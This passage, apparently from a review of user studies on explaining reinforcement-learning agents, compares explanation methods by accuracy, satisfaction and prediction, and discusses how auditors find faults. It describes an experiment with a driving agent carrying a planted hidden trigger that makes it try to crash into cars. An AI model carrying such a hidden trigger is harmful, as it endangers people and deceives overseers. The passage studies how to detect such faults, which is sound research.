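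Some studies measure only preference. Van der Waa and colleagues, who compare the consequences of two policies, showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which in each pair better helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations of the agent's overall strategy to those of a single action, and wanted plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best single action was usually obvious in their simple example, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Participants didn't have to use the explanations for anything, so the study can't show whether the ones they preferred would have taught them more.

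Amitai and colleagues, who built the COViz videos of actions not taken, measured both preference and accuracy. They trained three driving agents with different reward weights for changing lanes, speed and being in the right-hand lane. In their first study, 115 people watched clips of the agents and judged which rewards had more weight for each agent. One group saw only the clips, and the other groups also saw COViz, reward bars or both.

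| Explanation | Share of comparisons correct | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips alone | 0.31 | 5.40 |
| COViz | 0.42 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 5.29 |

The group with no explanations was the least accurate and reported the highest satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation. Their accuracy was again highest with the combination, at 0.63, but 26 of them ranked it last. Twenty-eight ranked COViz alone first, although it produced the lowest accuracy, 0.40. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". Reading two displays takes more effort than reading one, and people seem to rate the explanation lower because of it.

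*GANterfactual-RL*, which redraws a game frame so that the agent would act differently, found a similar split with three Ms. Pacman agents. Participants tried to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They averaged 0.8 correct out of 3 without explanations and 1.65 with the redrawn frames. The redrawn frames did not make them more satisfied, or better at choosing which agent should play on their behalf to score more points or survive longer. Pictures from an earlier method left participants significantly less satisfied than no explanation did.

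### What people can predict

In the study closest to a real "why not?" dialogue, Madumal and colleagues tested a tool that answers questions using a hand-drawn causal graph of StarCraft. They divided 120 people into four groups and showed them five short clips of the agent playing. Those in the explanation groups could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action, as often as they liked. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake.

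People given the main version of the causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, compared with 8.53 for people given no explanations. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so watching the clips alone taught people very little. People who asked more questions did not score higher. The explanations also didn't significantly increase trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent was not a trustworthy player. If so, an increase in trust would have been a bad result.

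Participants did get better at predicting the agent. But because the answers describe the game and not the policy, participants could have improved just by learning what sensible play looks like, which is enough to predict an agent that mostly plays sensibly, whatever its choices depend on.

Gajcin and Dusparic measured all three outcomes in one experiment. Participants studied two agents that hunt a dragon on a small grid. One goes round walls because chopping through them is penalised, while the other chops through them to save time. After exclusions, 63 people saw RACCER's altered states, which the agent could reach, and 58 saw GANterfactual-RL's.

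| Outcome | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the agent's action | 76.19% | 70.94% |
| Chose the right agent for a stated aim | 53.17% | 58.62% |

The difference in prediction was statistically significant. People also rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete. But when asked which agent they would choose to keep costs down, or to finish quickly, they did about as well as chance. They had learned to predict individual moves without noticing the one difference between the agents' aims. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

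Average prediction scores can also hide the cases that matter most. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people with no training in AI predicted 14 moves by an agent in a simple strategy game. After each prediction they saw the agent's move, with reward bars, importance maps, both or neither. At least 75% of the people given no explanations correctly predicted each of four moves. On the moves that went against people's intuitions, no group did better than guessing. For example, 77% of participants expected the agent to deal with an enemy tank near its friends, but it attacked a target elsewhere.

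People who saw both displays described the agent's overall method significantly better than people who saw neither. But at three moves they predicted worse than any other group, apparently because they tried to take everything into account.

Stating a contrast also does not always make an explanation easier to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. The rest memorised a simple rule for how a character called Alice moved in a maze, then used decision trees to predict the moves of another character, Bob. A complete tree showed Bob's move in every situation. A contrastive tree showed his move only where it differed from Alice's, and showed "same as Alice" everywhere else.

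People were never significantly faster or more accurate with the contrastive trees than with the complete ones, and never found them significantly easier, even when the contrastive trees had about half as many end points. When both trees were large, people were faster with the complete one. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind was extra work. An auditor who asks "why not A?" already has the foil in mind, so this result counts mainly against contrastive summaries of whole policies. Still, we can't assume that Miller's finding about what people want from explanations holds for every format.

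### Why a rationalisation can do well in these studies

Suppose people have to predict the delivery robot's choice at ten junctions where the blue strip marks the dry corridor. Without an explanation, they might expect it to take the shorter route half the time, and get five right. After reading "because A is wet", they would predict the dry corridor every time and get all ten right. They would probably also be satisfied with the answer, because they would avoid water themselves. A group told "because of the strip" would also get all ten right, but might well find the answer odd.

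As with surrogates, only a junction where the strip runs along the wet corridor would separate the two groups, and a researcher who picks typical situations may never include one. Gajcin and Dusparic, for instance, drew the states for learning and the states for testing from the same set of 20. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can predict an agent's usual behaviour, but it would not reveal that an explanation had taught them the wrong cause if the two causes always lead to the same action in those states.

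At a junction like that, the false answer can do harm. Someone who believes that the robot avoids water will confidently predict that it won't take the wet corridor, while someone with no explanation might guess correctly that it will.

### Finding a fault

Studies that plant a fault come closer to an audit. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. Then it switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find the trigger. Eight could search a library of clips by choosing conditions from menus, such as the car's starting and ending lanes. The other five watched a fixed series of clips that an algorithm had picked as important.

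Everyone first saw two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers. Four of the five people with the fixed clips included the right one, compared with two of the eight who could search. By the end, only one of the five gave exactly the right answer, compared with four of the eight. Three people in the fixed-clip group had abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one. One of them complained that even 100 more clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because they needed a way to refute their idea.

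Thirteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern makes sense. People could guess the cause from the clips but had no way to check it. A participant with the search tool could look for cases where the car was above another car but in a different lane, which is how an auditor would separate the two conditions.

However, the tool finds only clips of past events, and only by conditions its designers put in the menus. The menus covered lanes and positions but not speed, which people in an earlier test had asked for. If the tool held clips of the delivery robot's training runs, no search could find one with the strip in the wet corridor.

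Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, replaced ten of a simulated driving agent's decisions with others and asked seven reinforcement-learning developers to report anything abnormal. The developers found 87.1% of the replaced decisions when they used a tool that hides objects from the agent to see which ones affect its decision, and 66.2% when they used explanations learned from human commentary. The first tool also helped them find faults that the researchers had not introduced. With it, they reported 33 other decisions, and fellow practitioners agreed that 27 of those were abnormal.

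Part of the advantage may come from the interface. The better tool let developers edit the agent's observations and watch its behaviour change, while the human-style explanations were plain text. The planted decisions also replaced the policy's own choices. Spotting a decision that doesn't fit is easier than recognising that a policy has learned the wrong rule and follows it consistently.

Before building the tool, Wu and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, some of whom had caught rationalisations in their own work. One developer's system produced the explanation that a car was accelerating because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer didn't believe the policy could reason like that, and thought the road might have been going downhill. Another practitioner had received similar explanations for opposite actions in two similar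 situations. Both noticed the problem because they knew more about the policy than an ordinary user would.

### The questions nobody asks

Participants in such studies usually know that something is wrong, whereas an auditor often has to notice the failure first. Amitai and colleagues told their participants that the faulty car was trying to crash. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations help people identify the causes of an agent's failures, with 70 participants. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people debugged teams of language-model agents after a failed run, with the expected output next to the wrong one.

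One of the practitioners Wu and colleagues interviewed described the usual method, which is to watch the agent and pick out "the decisions that seem irrational to humans". This comes naturally, because people ask "why not?" when something surprises them. But it misses policies that do the expected thing for the wrong reason, since nothing prompts anyone to ask about them.

The delivery robot is an example of this gap. Somebody who expected it to take the short corridor might ask why it didn't, but somebody who knows that A is wet would expect it to take B and so wouldn't think to ask. The better an auditor understands the building, the less likely they are to question this choice. Auditors wouldn't have questioned the CoinRun agent either, because it ran towards the coin in every training level.

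A researcher or an algorithm can choose the foil instead of the user. COViz normally uses the agent's second-best action. Gajcin and Dusparic showed alternatives only for chopping and shooting, because they considered these the most interesting actions. In the GANterfactual-RL study, the alternative at an intersection was a direction picked at random, the choice least influenced by anyone's expectations. But a different foil helps little in the robot's case, because the robot has only two corridors to choose from and "why not A?" is already the right question about its route.

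A display that people don't have to ask for can also expose a flaw behind ordinary-looking moves. The agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these estimates in training, when some of its random exploratory moves hit friendly units. Once trained, it never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option, so its moves gave little sign of the problem. Some participants saw reward bars, which showed the estimates for every option at every move. Eight of them noticed the problem, but most did not, and nobody noticed it without the bars.

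An auditor can also question randomly chosen decisions, whether or not they look strange. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips, and the strip ran along the wet corridor on ten of them. A random sample of 50 trips has about a 40% chance of including at least one of those ten. If the strip marked the dry corridor on all 1,000 trips, no sample will include a bad choice.
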